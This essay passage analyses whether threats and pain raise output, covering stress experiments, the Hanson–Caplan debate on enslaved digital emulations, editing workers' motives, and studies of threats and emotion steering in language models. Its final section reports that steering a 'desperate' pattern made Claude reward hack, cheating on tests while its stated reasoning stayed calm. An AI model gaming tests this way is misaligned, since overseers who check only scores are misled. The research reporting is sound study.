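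Even the effect on working memory does not appear in every review. *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory*, a review of 51 studies of social stress, found that it lowered executive function but not working memory. The type of test may explain some of the disagreement. *Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress* (Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025), which combined 42 studies of 2,008 people, found that stress reduced accuracy only when people had to both hold information in mind and keep updating it. Stress should therefore make it harder to keep a running total as new figures come in, but have little effect on remembering a phone number.

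In Calderan and colleagues' experiment, stressed people answered as quickly as the others but made more mistakes, much like the strongly shocked mice. An overseer who watched only their speed would miss the extra mistakes.

### How much output this could cost

In the worked example with guns, force stopped being profitable once it lowered the value of a success by about a sixth. A loss of 0.3 standard deviations would usually be smaller than that. If the standard deviation of output among workers is 20 percent of the average, for example, the loss is 6 percent. It would reach a sixth only if the standard deviation were more than half the average.

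A small drop in average attention can cause much larger losses when each mistake does a lot of damage. Suppose that every day in a large foundry, the 1 percent of workers with the poorest attention each ruin a casting. If attention follows a bell curve and fear lowers everyone's by 0.3 standard deviations, 2.1 percent will fall below the level at which workers ruin castings. If each ruined casting wipes out 20 days of one worker's output, losses will rise from 20 percent of the foundry's output to 43 percent, even though most workers will do their jobs as well as before.

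### Working under the threat of a shock

A coerced worker is afraid while working, but in many stress experiments the unpleasant part is over before the test begins. Threat-of-shock experiments are closer to the worker's situation. Researchers tell volunteers that they may get an electric shock at any moment, then compare their performance under this threat with their performance when they know they are safe.

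*The impact of anxiety upon cognition* (Robinson, Vytal and colleagues, 2013) reviewed experiments in which people were threatened with electric shocks. The threat usually impaired working memory, especially for locations. But it also made people quicker to recognize fearful faces and better at finding their way through a virtual maze, and in several studies it helped them remember lists of words.

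The threat of a shock also helps people withhold a response. In *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013) had 22 volunteers respond to a frequent signal but not to a rare one. The volunteers mistakenly responded to the rare signal less often when they were expecting a shock.

Robinson, Vytal and colleagues tested planning with a puzzle in which people work out how many moves it would take to make two patterns match. On the hardest problems, people were right 28 percent of the time when safe and 32 percent under threat, a difference the researchers count as no effect. Planning several moves ahead ordinarily counts as complex thinking, so fear doesn't impair all complex thinking.

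The threat of a shock does not always do more harm to harder tasks, although the Yerkes-Dodson law suggests it would. In one experiment in the review, people said whether a picture showed a house or a building while ignoring a word printed over it. The threat made them worse at this when the word was misleading. In another experiment, from the same research group, people named the color of a printed word while ignoring its meaning, and the threat made them better at it. The second task seems to have been harder, because even when people were safe and nothing was misleading, they made errors on 14 percent of trials, compared with 3 percent in the first. The review suggests that an easy task leaves people with attention to spare for distractions, including their own worries, while a hard one takes all of it. Similarly, the threat interfered with easy tests of verbal memory but not hard ones,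 and the hard ones reduced people's anxiety.

Shields and colleagues found the opposite: stress did more damage when the demands on memory were high. Perhaps a hard task can crowd out fear of something that might happen now, but not the aftereffects of something that has already happened. Whatever the reason, an employer could not predict the effect of fear just from how difficult the work is.

The shocks in these experiments also came regardless of how well people did, so they caused fear but didn't punish poor performance. A field hand who feared a whipping for picking too little at least had a reason to concentrate on picking. The review suggests that anxiety may help people find their way when it is connected to the task and hinder them when it isn't. If this applies more widely, threats tied to output would harm the work less than unpredictable beatings would.

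### Stopping an action and starting a new one

If fear makes people better at holding back, threats should suit jobs where workers mainly need to avoid a particular mistake, such as opening the wrong valve, more than jobs where they need to try something new. The mice had only two boxes to choose from, so a shock in the black one was enough for them to learn where to go. A worker who is punished for doing a job one way may have dozens of other options, including doing as little as possible.

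Suppose a worker has ideas for improving a machine, and one in five would succeed. If the employer pays 10 for each success, the worker earns an average of 2 per idea and will suggest ideas if doing so takes little effort. If the employer instead imposes a punishment of 2 for each failure, the worker faces an average punishment of 1.6 per idea suggested and none for keeping quiet. The employer could punish workers for keeping quiet, but would then also punish those who had no ideas. Norilsk's managers, for example, could hardly have punished the engineer Gayevsky for failing to think of an improvement they had not thought of themselves.

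### Stress hormones and the prefrontal cortex

Stress makes the body release adrenaline and noradrenaline, which prepare it to fight or run, and cortisol, which frees up energy. *Acute stress negatively impacts on-task behavior and lecture comprehension* describes how these hormones act on the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, and the hippocampus, which supports memory. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, describe the result as a shift from deliberate to automatic behavior. They say working memory suffers mainly in the first 10 minutes after stress and again after 25 minutes.

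Cortisol can't be the whole explanation. Shields and colleagues compared studies of stress with studies that gave people cortisol directly. Cortisol impaired working memory at first but improved it after about an hour, whereas the harm from stress grew with time. The amount of cortisol doesn't explain this difference, since even a small dose raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does. Shields and colleagues suggest that molecules involved in inflammation, which also rise under stress but peak later, may be partly responsible.

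If stress pushes people toward automatic behavior, practice should help protect their performance. An experienced weaver can do much of the job by habit, while an apprentice has to think about each step. Most volunteers in these experiments are closer to the apprentice because the test is new to them. The results may therefore exaggerate how much fear would harm skilled routine work. Employers can also move people who panic to other jobs, which would leave the careful work to the people least affected by fear.

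### Longer and harsher fear

The experiments use mild, brief stress on volunteers who can usually stop whenever they like. Enslaved people and camp prisoners lived under threat for years, often while hungry or short of sleep. Shields and colleagues note that it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps unethical, to put people under long-lasting stress for an experiment.

The threat of a shock helps healthy volunteers find their way through a maze, but people with anxiety disorders tend to do worse than others at such tasks. Years of fear may therefore damage an ability that a few minutes of fear improves. The comparison is rough, because many of these patients also have depression and their anxiety was not randomly assigned.

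Lasting fear can be studied in ordinary workplaces, where some employees work for abusive bosses for years, but its effects are hard to isolate there because a boss may become abusive when a team is doing badly. If a manager shouts only in weeks when output is low, shouting and low output will go together even if the shouting has no effect. Researchers would need cases in which employees got a harsher boss for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a retirement in another department.

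Laboratory experiments also provide little evidence about ill will, Fenoaltea's other reason for thinking that pain spoils careful work. Volunteers have little reason to resent the researchers and nothing valuable to damage if they do.

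## Would owners of digital workers use pain? The dispute between Hanson and Caplan

Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether owners of digital workers, called emulations or ems, would use pain to make them work. Unlike volunteers in stress experiments, who go home after an hour or two, an em might never be able to leave, and its owner could copy it, pause it or restart it from a saved state.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which ems have taken over most jobs from humans. An employer trains one em for a job and then makes as many copies as the work requires. Ems can afford to save a backup of their minds every five minutes of experienced time, and they keep recordings of their lives. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that begin with the working day and end or retire by its close.

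Cheap copying pushes wages down. Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of running the em's computer, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. In the book, almost all wages end up within about a factor of four of the hardware cost.

Hanson also argues in the book that pain would rarely be useful, since employers in advanced industrial jobs hardly ever use it today. Caplan answered in his first critique, on the economics website Econlib (2016), that free workers would quit if employers tried it. He is right that the rarity of physical punishment in modern jobs is poor evidence about workers who cannot leave.

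### Caplan's argument for harsh owners

Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves". He thinks that neither the public nor the law would protect them, because people sympathize mainly with other humans. On Econlib, he predicts that people would treat ems worse than they treat animals, more like characters in a videogame.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson objects that the first scans would destroy the original brain. Volunteers would agree to this only if they expected decent treatment as ems, and without volunteers someone would have to kill people to scan them. The need for volunteers might protect the first ems, but not necessarily later copies. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson accepts that attitudes could change and that copies of one enslaved em could fill a whole sector of the economy. An em owner would therefore need to enslave only one good worker, rather than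 buy every worker as a cotton planter did.

Caplan adds that owners facing no legal or moral barrier would choose to copy the brains of docile people, because docile workers need less torture to make them obey. In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that docility also has drawbacks. Employers sometimes want people who take the initiative or can persuade others. Personality researchers link docility with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were "robot-like" in this way, and he later complained that Caplan had not responded. But Hanson's evidence comes from people who could quit, so it doesn't show how docile people would perform under threat.

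Docility also weakens Caplan's own case for pain, because an em that serves its employer without complaint needs few threats. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested that instead of torturing ems, an owner could copy the ones that did best in each job. Threats would then be useful only for getting effort that even carefully chosen workers held back.

Caplan thinks owners could find out how much effort a digital worker is capable of by testing copies. An owner would make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives to excel and see what they achieved, then demand the same from every other copy and threaten "horrible pain" for falling short. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan argues that slaveholders offered rewards because they lacked this information. If they had threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, they would have had to kill 90 percent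 of their slaves.

Caplan does not find this prospect terrible, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. He thinks they would feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder", though he concedes on Econlib that if they are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". One reader on Econlib (2016) objected that torturing copies to discover their ability presupposes that they are conscious. But the economic argument does not require consciousness, because an accurate emulation would respond to threats as the original person would, whether or not it felt anything.

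### What test copies could reveal

On the hypothetical cotton farm, a quota earned the owner more than a reward did when all the pickers were equally able and the owner knew it. Copies of one em would nearly meet these conditions, so this part of Caplan's reasoning is sound.

But the tested copies might hide what they can do, because a high score would raise the quota for every other copy, much as a good harvest could raise a serf household's dues. Hanson expects ems to trust other copies of themselves more than people today trust their families, so a tested em might hold back to protect them. Fear for its own life could outweigh that loyalty. The owner could also conceal the test, since Hanson thinks ems sometimes couldn't tell a simulation from reality.

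Hanson grants that employers would know a much-copied em's permanent abilities very well. But he argues that most information rents in complex jobs come from what workers learn on the spot, such as what kind of rock a digger has hit that day.

Suppose an em can process 120 insurance claims on a day when the claims are simple and 80 when they are complicated. Both kinds of day are equally common, and only the em knows which kind it is having. With a quota of 100, it stops at 100 on simple days, and on complicated days it does its best but processes only 80. It averages 90 claims a day, although it could average 100.

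Copying offers a partial solution even here. The owner could give the same batch of claims to two copies and punish the slower one. Checking one batch in twenty this way would add 5 percent to running costs. If the punishment were severe enough, checking one in a thousand might be enough, which would add only 0.1 percent. But two copies of the same mind might both work slowly, each expecting the other to reason the same way and do the same.

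### Why noisy results could mean more pain

Hanson's post tells a parable about getting oarsmen on a galley to row hard. If the boss can watch each man, a whip is enough. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish or spare the whole crew. And if he knows only when the ship arrived, weather and luck affect the arrival time so much that rowing harder barely changes a man's chance of punishment.

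For example, suppose rowing hard takes a man 1 unit of effort and raises the chance of arriving on time from 50 to 52 percent. He will row hard only if arriving late is at least 50 units worse for him than arriving on time. If the boss creates this whole gap by punishing late arrivals, men who row hard will still be punished on 48 percent of voyages, so they will suffer an average of 24 units of pain for each unit of effort the boss obtains.

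Hanson notes that noise weakens rewards as well as punishments, so it gives owners little reason to prefer rewards. The boss of a real galley would have limited punishment because injured men row badly. An em owner could restore the crew from a backup, so they might respond to noisy results by inflicting more pain.

Information rents also need not be paid in money. The owner in the insurance example could impose a daily punishment and shorten it a little for every claim the em processed. The em would then process 120 claims on simple days and 80 on complicated ones. Its rent would be a shorter punishment, and it would suffer more on complicated days through no fault of its own. Noise and local knowledge can thus limit what an owner extracts without leading the owner to treat the em more kindly.

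### Sabotage, stress and restarting the worker

Hanson's points about sabotage and stress are better reasons for avoiding pain in particular, and they resemble Fenoaltea's points about ill will and anxiety. Columella's advice to treat vineyard slaves mildly is consistent with the point about sabotage. Laboratory experiments provide only modest support for the point about stress.

Em owners would have defenses against sabotage that planters lacked. Good records would make it harder to pad output as Gulag prisoners did. Hanson also suggests that ems could read the surface of each other's minds, and that an em in an unusual situation would suspect a simulated test and behave loyally. But a recording of a lawyer reading a contract might not show whether she missed a clause on purpose. To judge that, the owner would need to pay for another worker who understood the contract as well as she did.

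Restarting workers could remove resentment altogether. An owner could punish an em in the evening and begin the next day with a copy saved before the punishment, which would have no injury or grudge. But the copy would not remember the punishment, so the owner would have to convince it that the threat was real. It would also lack whatever the em had learned that day. This matters because, as Hanson pointed out in a comment on Econlib, workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

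A reader of *The Future of Slavery* suggested that an owner could make the threat of punishment believable by raising one em in an extremely punishing environment, copying it, and only pretending to be ready to punish the copies. A million workers could then remember pain that the owner had inflicted once. But they would also remember who had inflicted it, so they would still hold a grudge against the owner as well as fear him.

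Ems would also find it harder to escape. An owner could cut off a worker's connection to the outside, which would probably cost much less than guards and patrols. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more force when guns are cheaper. Hanson expects that ems would usually have a right to end their own lives, but an owner who ignored this right could restart them from a backup. Hanson says the only current trends he can think of that favor slavery are easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape.

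### Does complex work protect the worker?

Hanson thinks the long trend toward complex work outweighs these advantages. He notes that slaveholders treated artisans, city workers and household servants better than field hands, and that modern firms have replaced many detailed, harsh rules with broad incentives and good treatment. He expects most em jobs to be more complex still. His view is supported by the practice of ironmasters in Maryland and Virginia, who preferred payments to whipping.

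Caplan explains the same pattern differently on Econlib. He thinks owners sympathized with the servants they saw every day, and rewarded artisans because they could not tell how productive an artisan should be. If he is right about artisans, owners would lose this reason to reward skilled digital workers once they could test copies to learn how productive each worker should be. The historical evidence cannot show which explanation is right, because most work that needs care is also hard to observe.

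Caplan also argues that terror can be effective in complex work, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. The example shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but not that fear improved it. American scientists had already built a bomb without the threat of execution.

Caplan blames the low productivity of Soviet and Nazi camps on their purpose, which he says was to crush enemies. But Norilsk's managers cared more about producing nickel than about punishing prisoners, and they too came to rely on sentence credits and wages. Caplan could reply that the managers did not know what each prisoner could do. Field experiments don't support him either, because penalties in them worked hardly better than bonuses of the same size. His case depends on threats far more severe than any researchers have tested on complex work.

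Hanson accepts that the threat of pain plausibly made plantation slaves produce more, and that the same treatment would probably suit some em jobs, since "the em world is big, with many corners". He also expects stronger competition to bring more punishment at work than there is today. For typical jobs, however, he thinks a creditor who let an em choose its own job and collected payments on a debt could do about as well as an owner with full control.

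### When a worker earns barely more than it costs to run

Suppose an em's daily work is worth 1.00 and running it costs 0.99. A free em that earns the full 1.00 has 0.01 left after paying for its computer. An owner who seizes the wage still has to pay for the computer, so gains at most 0.01. This is why Hanson says slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, a view that also fits Domar's thesis.

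Almost any expense would eliminate such a small gain. Six minutes of punishment in a ten-hour day would occupy the computer for 1 percent of the time and cost about 0.01. The gain would also disappear if customers would pay 1 percent more for work by free ems. Coercion is then profitable only if the threat of pain raises output by more than it costs.

In the table, enforcement covers both monitoring and punishment. The last row shows a job in which a free em would produce 2.00.

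| What the owner does | Value of output | Running cost | Enforcement | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes the wage, output unchanged | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Uses threats that raise output by 5% | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uses threats that lower output by 5% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Uses threats that lower output by 5% in a better-paid job | 1.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

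Low wages therefore make it pointless to seize the wage, but not to use pain. If threats raised output by 5 percent, the owner would earn five times as much as from seizing the wage alone and could undercut competitors who used no threats, but the owner would go out of business if threats lowered output by the same amount.

The laboratory evidence is too imprecise to show whether threats would raise or lower output overall. Stress might reduce output by a few percent and greater effort might make up for it, but nobody has measured both effects together under threats as severe as Caplan imagines.

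The last row of the table matters because Hanson's own range includes wages of up to about four times the hardware cost. An owner would still have to pay for hardware and training, but could seize the extra pay that a free em would receive for competing. At wages that high, coercion could be profitable even if it made the em work worse. The profit would last only until rivals had equally good workers to copy and drove down the price of the work.

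The limit of 0.01 also depends on the running cost covering only time the owner needs. Hanson calculates that an em that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per working hour as one that also rests for sixteen. If part of the 0.99 pays for a free em's leisure, an owner could take that part too. But Hanson expects free ems to make such short-lived copies willingly, which would leave little leisure to take.

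### Pain at work and suffering on a very large scale

Some writers on the long-term future study this question because digital workers could eventually far outnumber humans. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss "sentient tools", beings that more powerful agents create to perform tasks. They think that, unless suffering is very important for performing the task, owners could avoid most of it and keep most of the beings' productivity, so even a little concern for the beings could prevent much of their suffering.

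In a highly competitive economy, even a slight productive advantage from suffering could push owners to use it. Suppose frightened ems produce 2 percent more than unfrightened ones, after the cost of the threats. Society could spare them the fear by giving up about 2 percent of output. But an owner with a 1 percent profit margin could not afford to stop using threats while competitors continued. Mild concern for ems would then protect them only if it led to a rule that bound every owner, or if customers paid extra for work done without threats.

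Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, raises the possibility that builders will leave out the capacity to suffer, but says this depends on "the usefulness of suffering". Builders of Hanson's ems would not have much choice. Ems would be copies of brains that nobody understood well enough to redesign beyond a few adjustments, so they would presumably inherit whatever makes humans respond to pain. Anthis is also more hopeful about beings who can leave a bad situation, which an enslaved em could not do.

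DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses risks of suffering on a cosmic scale ("s-risks"). It uses slavery as a model for incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. DiGiovanni excludes corporal punishment from this description because slaveholders inflicted it on purpose. A pain incentive is hard to classify this way, since the owner causes the pain deliberately but wants only the work. If the threat of pain nearly always worked, most of the suffering would come from fear, overwork and captivity, which are closer to side effects.

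DiGiovanni is unsure how easy it would be to design digital minds that do such work with little or no suffering. If it is very easy, an s-risk from forced digital labor is unlikely by default, but if it is difficult, some owners may not have enough reason to make the effort.

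## If motivation can be edited, is coercion still needed?

Threats, guards and punishments are expensive ways to make unwilling people work. An owner of digital workers might instead be able to edit what they want or enjoy. If an edit makes a digital worker want to process insurance claims all day, its owner gains nothing by threatening it.

Such a worker would choose to make the effort without any bonus or beating and would rather keep the job than leave it, so both of the employer's constraints would hold at no cost. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) expect that people will eventually be able to engineer and inspect AIs' motives well enough to give a principal "highly aligned agents". They also note that punishment, which deters people who care what happens to them, might not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group's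 goal.

### Guilt and inspiration

Employers of humans already spend money on changing how workers feel about their jobs. *Motivational investments and financial incentives* (Ghatak and Wahhaj, 2025) models a firm that can do this and also pays a bonus for success. The worker's effort is again the chance of success, and the firm cannot fine a worker who fails. The firm can invest in guilt, which makes it more unpleasant to fall short of the effort society expects, or in inspiration, which makes effort less of a burden.

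Let A be the value of a success, b the bonus, e the effort and m the amount of motivation the firm has bought. The worker's utility is then

be − e²/2 − m(A − e)²/2 with guilt

be − e²/(2m) with inspiration

The expected effort in the first line is A because Ghatak and Wahhaj set the social norm at the effort that is best for the firm and the worker together. The worker raises effort until the burden of a little more would equal its benefit. This gives e = (b + mA)/(1 + m) with guilt and e = mb with inspiration.

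The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with a success worth 0.80. The guilt rows use m = 1, while the inspiration row uses m = 2, which halves the burden of any given effort. The profit figures exclude what the firm spends on motivation.

| | Bonus for success | Effort, or chance of success | Firm's profit | Worker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
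| Guilt, worker cannot leave | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| Guilt, worker can leave and get 0 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Inspiration | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Inspiration doubles both the firm's profit and the worker's utility. Guilt doubles the profit of a firm with captive workers, because it can stop paying them and still get the same effort. Ghatak and Wahhaj do not consider captives, since workers in their model can always get at least zero utility by refusing. A worker with that choice would turn down the job in the second row, so the firm has to pay a bonus of 0.33 to make up for the guilt.

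Ghatak and Wahhaj prove that once workers are close to refusing the job, better alternatives lead the firm to invest less in guilt and more in inspiration. An owner who has used guns to make those alternatives worse therefore has more reason to invest in guilt. Changing how workers feel could replace physical punishment without improving their lives.

They offer Amazon's warehouses as a possible example of guilt. The company tracks workers through their handheld scanners, and in a survey 41 percent of its American warehouse workers said they felt pressure to work faster most or all of the time. Criticism of this surveillance grew early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when other jobs were scarce. In late 2021, when Amazon was struggling to hire, workers told the Washington Post that it was reprimanding them less. This fits the model, but a worker who fears dismissal may work faster without feeling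 guilty.

Ghatak and Wahhaj also used a survey of management practices at more than 10,000 organizations in 20 countries. Where unemployment was unusually low, firms with more educated workers tended to track performance less and reward it more, as the model predicts. But which of these results were statistically significant depended on the cutoff for unusually low unemployment, and better-educated workers may need less tracking for other reasons.

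Inspiration in this model only makes effort less tiresome, so a worker who gets no bonus still makes no effort. An edit to a digital mind could make the work itself enjoyable, and the owner would then need neither a bonus nor a threat.

### One edit shared by many copies

A planter who persuaded one person to work willingly had to start again with the next. The owner of a digital worker could edit it once and then copy it. Suppose that developing the edit costs F and that N copies share it, while supervising and punishing one copy costs s per period over T periods. The edit is cheaper than threats if

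F/N < sT

Suppose an em's daily work is worth 1.00, and supervising and punishing it costs 0.01 a day. Over 1,000 working days, coercion would cost 10 per copy. To find a good edit, developers might test 1,000 versions on 100 copies each for ten days. Those million days of testing would cost about 1 million if running an em costs about 1 a day. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what such an edit would cost.

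| Number of copies | Cost of the edit per copy | Cost of threats per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 million | 0.10 | 10 |

Only the total number of days worked matters, so short lives do not change the result. The edit breaks even after 100 million working days, whether 100,000 copies work for 1,000 days each or 100 million spurs work for one day each.

The formula assumes that edited and threatened workers produce the same amount. If fear lowered output by 0.05 a day, threats would in effect cost 0.06 a day, and the edit would break even at about 17,000 copies instead of 100,000. If the edit lowered output by more than 0.01 a day, threats would be cheaper no matter how many copies shared the edit.

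Hanson's ems might be hard to edit, because they would be copies of brains that nobody understood well. Their owner could instead search for a person who already loved the work, and F would be the cost of the search. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, thinks that people would agree to extensive changes to their minds if the alternative was starvation. Chwe's poorest workers accept beatings for the same reason. People facing starvation might ask for little more than a promise that nobody would leave them in terrible pain.

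### Which mood is most productive?

Bostrom (2014) argues in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, that we could not infer how an emulation felt from its living conditions, because its owner could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. Mood would then be "a matter of choice", and owners seeking the highest return would choose the most productive mood for each job.

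He leaves open which mood that would be. If it is joyful eagerness, an economy of emulations could be close to paradise. But in most jobs it might be a sullen or anxious fixation on getting the work done without mistakes. He imagines a worker that runs at full speed on a treadmill and will get its next break in 49 years, when it dies.

Most people today say they are quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom considers this weak evidence that happiness would help emulations function. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it made people popular by showing that they were healthy and had good prospects. An emulation that processes insurance claims alone would not benefit from being popular.

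In laboratory experiments, the threat of a shock helped volunteers hold back wrong responses, but stress made people less accurate at some memory tasks. An owner who could set workers' moods at will might therefore choose anxiety for some jobs and not for others. The owner could produce that anxiety without threatening anyone, so workers could go on suffering after punishment had ended.

Bostrom also suggests that pain and pleasure might eventually disappear from the economy, because artificial minds less like human brains might work better by explicitly calculating how good each outcome would be. He adds that such minds might not be conscious, in which case a thriving economy could contain almost nothing of value.

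### Designing what a mind wants

An owner could also edit what a worker wants without changing its mood. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a digital mind could have wishes that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a particular red button at least once. A worker whose only wish was to finish the next claim would be nearly as easy to satisfy.

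Digital minds might not need pain as strong as ours. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers would not have to copy this imbalance. In the formal models, effort depends only on the gap between success and failure. A mind that felt 20 units of pleasure after success and 10 after failure would therefore try as hard as one that felt 5 units of pleasure after success and 5 of pain after failure.

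Whether an edited worker is coerced depends partly on when the edit takes place. Someone who creates a mind that loves processing claims does not override any wish the mind already had. But an owner who edits an unwilling em until it is willing uses force once instead of threatening it every day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved copy of a mind approve or veto changes to the later one, which would help in such cases.

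Shulman and Bostrom do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives. In their earlier paper, they note that a programmer has to choose some motives anyway, whereas human parents can leave their child's genes alone. But they worry about engineered consent in both papers. In the earlier one, they warn that an engineered person could have other desires that the new ones suppress, though they add that designers might be able to give digital minds a more unified set of desires. In the later one, they advise against making minds that would probably be unhappy, even if those minds would endorse the decision to make them.

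### How suffering could outlast coercion

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested training an AI doctor to be excited to get up each morning and help patients. It would be happy, and nobody would need to force it to work. Shulman called this solution "not complete", because developers would first have to learn how to produce such a mind, and might make others suffer along the way. They might also produce an AI that only pretended to love its work.

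The million days of testing in the invented example could include many such failures. Developers might also use crude methods for years before they found good ones. Bostrom and Shulman compare the negative rewards in today's AI training to electric shocks on animals, because the effects on behavior can look similar. But they admit that it is hard to tell pain from pleasure in current systems. A negative reward is weak evidence of pain, because a developer who gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, instead of 0 and −1, creates the same difference between the two outcomes.

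An edit could also damage the worker's abilities. A safety inspector whose owner has made it content with everything it sees may stop noticing faults. The owner would then be better off leaving the inspector's dislike of faults in place, even if that made its working life unpleasant. If threats reduced output by only 1 percent, an edit that made the inspector 2 percent less useful would give the owner a reason to go back to threats. And if anxiety itself made the worker more productive, making the worker happier would reduce output.

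Even if a happy worker and a miserable one produced the same amount, an owner who did not care might never find out which one they had. Shulman cites a poll in which about 84 percent of people said AIs should be subservient to humans and about 75 percent said nobody should torture them. He compares this to attitudes toward animals, where most people oppose cruelty but accept a great deal of harm that is slightly convenient for humans, and the police put little effort into stopping even deliberate abuse.

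Some customers might also want the suffering itself. Shulman mentions sadists who create chatbot characters to abuse them, and people who want an AI friend to be truly sad when things go badly for them. An AI could perhaps act these parts while feeling fine, but that would not satisfy a customer who insists on real sadness. Improving the AI's motivation would not remove this demand for suffering.

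### Threats, tips and emotions in language models

Researchers have begun to test related questions on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which they can bribe or threaten just by typing. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now old models, by adding a sentence to the end of each task that either promised a tip of between $1 and $1,000 for a perfect response or said there would be no tip. A model cannot spend a tip, so if such a promise changes its answers, the wording is the cause.

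Studies of threats have the same problem. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that threats in prompts exposed weaknesses in models but also improved performance in some cases. It calls these results correlational, because a threat also makes a prompt more complex and may direct more of the model's attention to the task. A better test would compare each threat with an equally long and urgent sentence that contains no threat. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) likewise notes that several studies have found effects from emotional prompts, but that researchers still know little about their causes.

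*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) distinguishes emotional prompts from steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity directly. Steering is much closer to editing a worker's motives. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then strengthen a pattern and see what changed.

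The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity a score like a chess player's rating. When they strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity, its score rose by an average of 212 points. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, the first change would raise that to about 77 percent and the second would lower it to about 15 percent. The researchers changed which tasks the model said it preferred without offering or threatening anything. But the test measured only stated preferences, so it does not show that the model would do the preferred tasks better.

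In other experiments in the same study, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The model cheated by reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure. Desperation therefore made the work less reliable, though an owner who checked only the scores might have thought it helped.

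Neither the prompting experiments nor the steering experiments show that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings do not imply subjective experience, and they found no lasting pattern of activity that would amount to a mood. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the emotion patterns change the model's output but do not reorganize its attention, decision speed and motivation the way fear does in an animal. The model's own words are also a poor guide, since in some tests it reasoned calmly while the "desperate" pattern was making it cheat.
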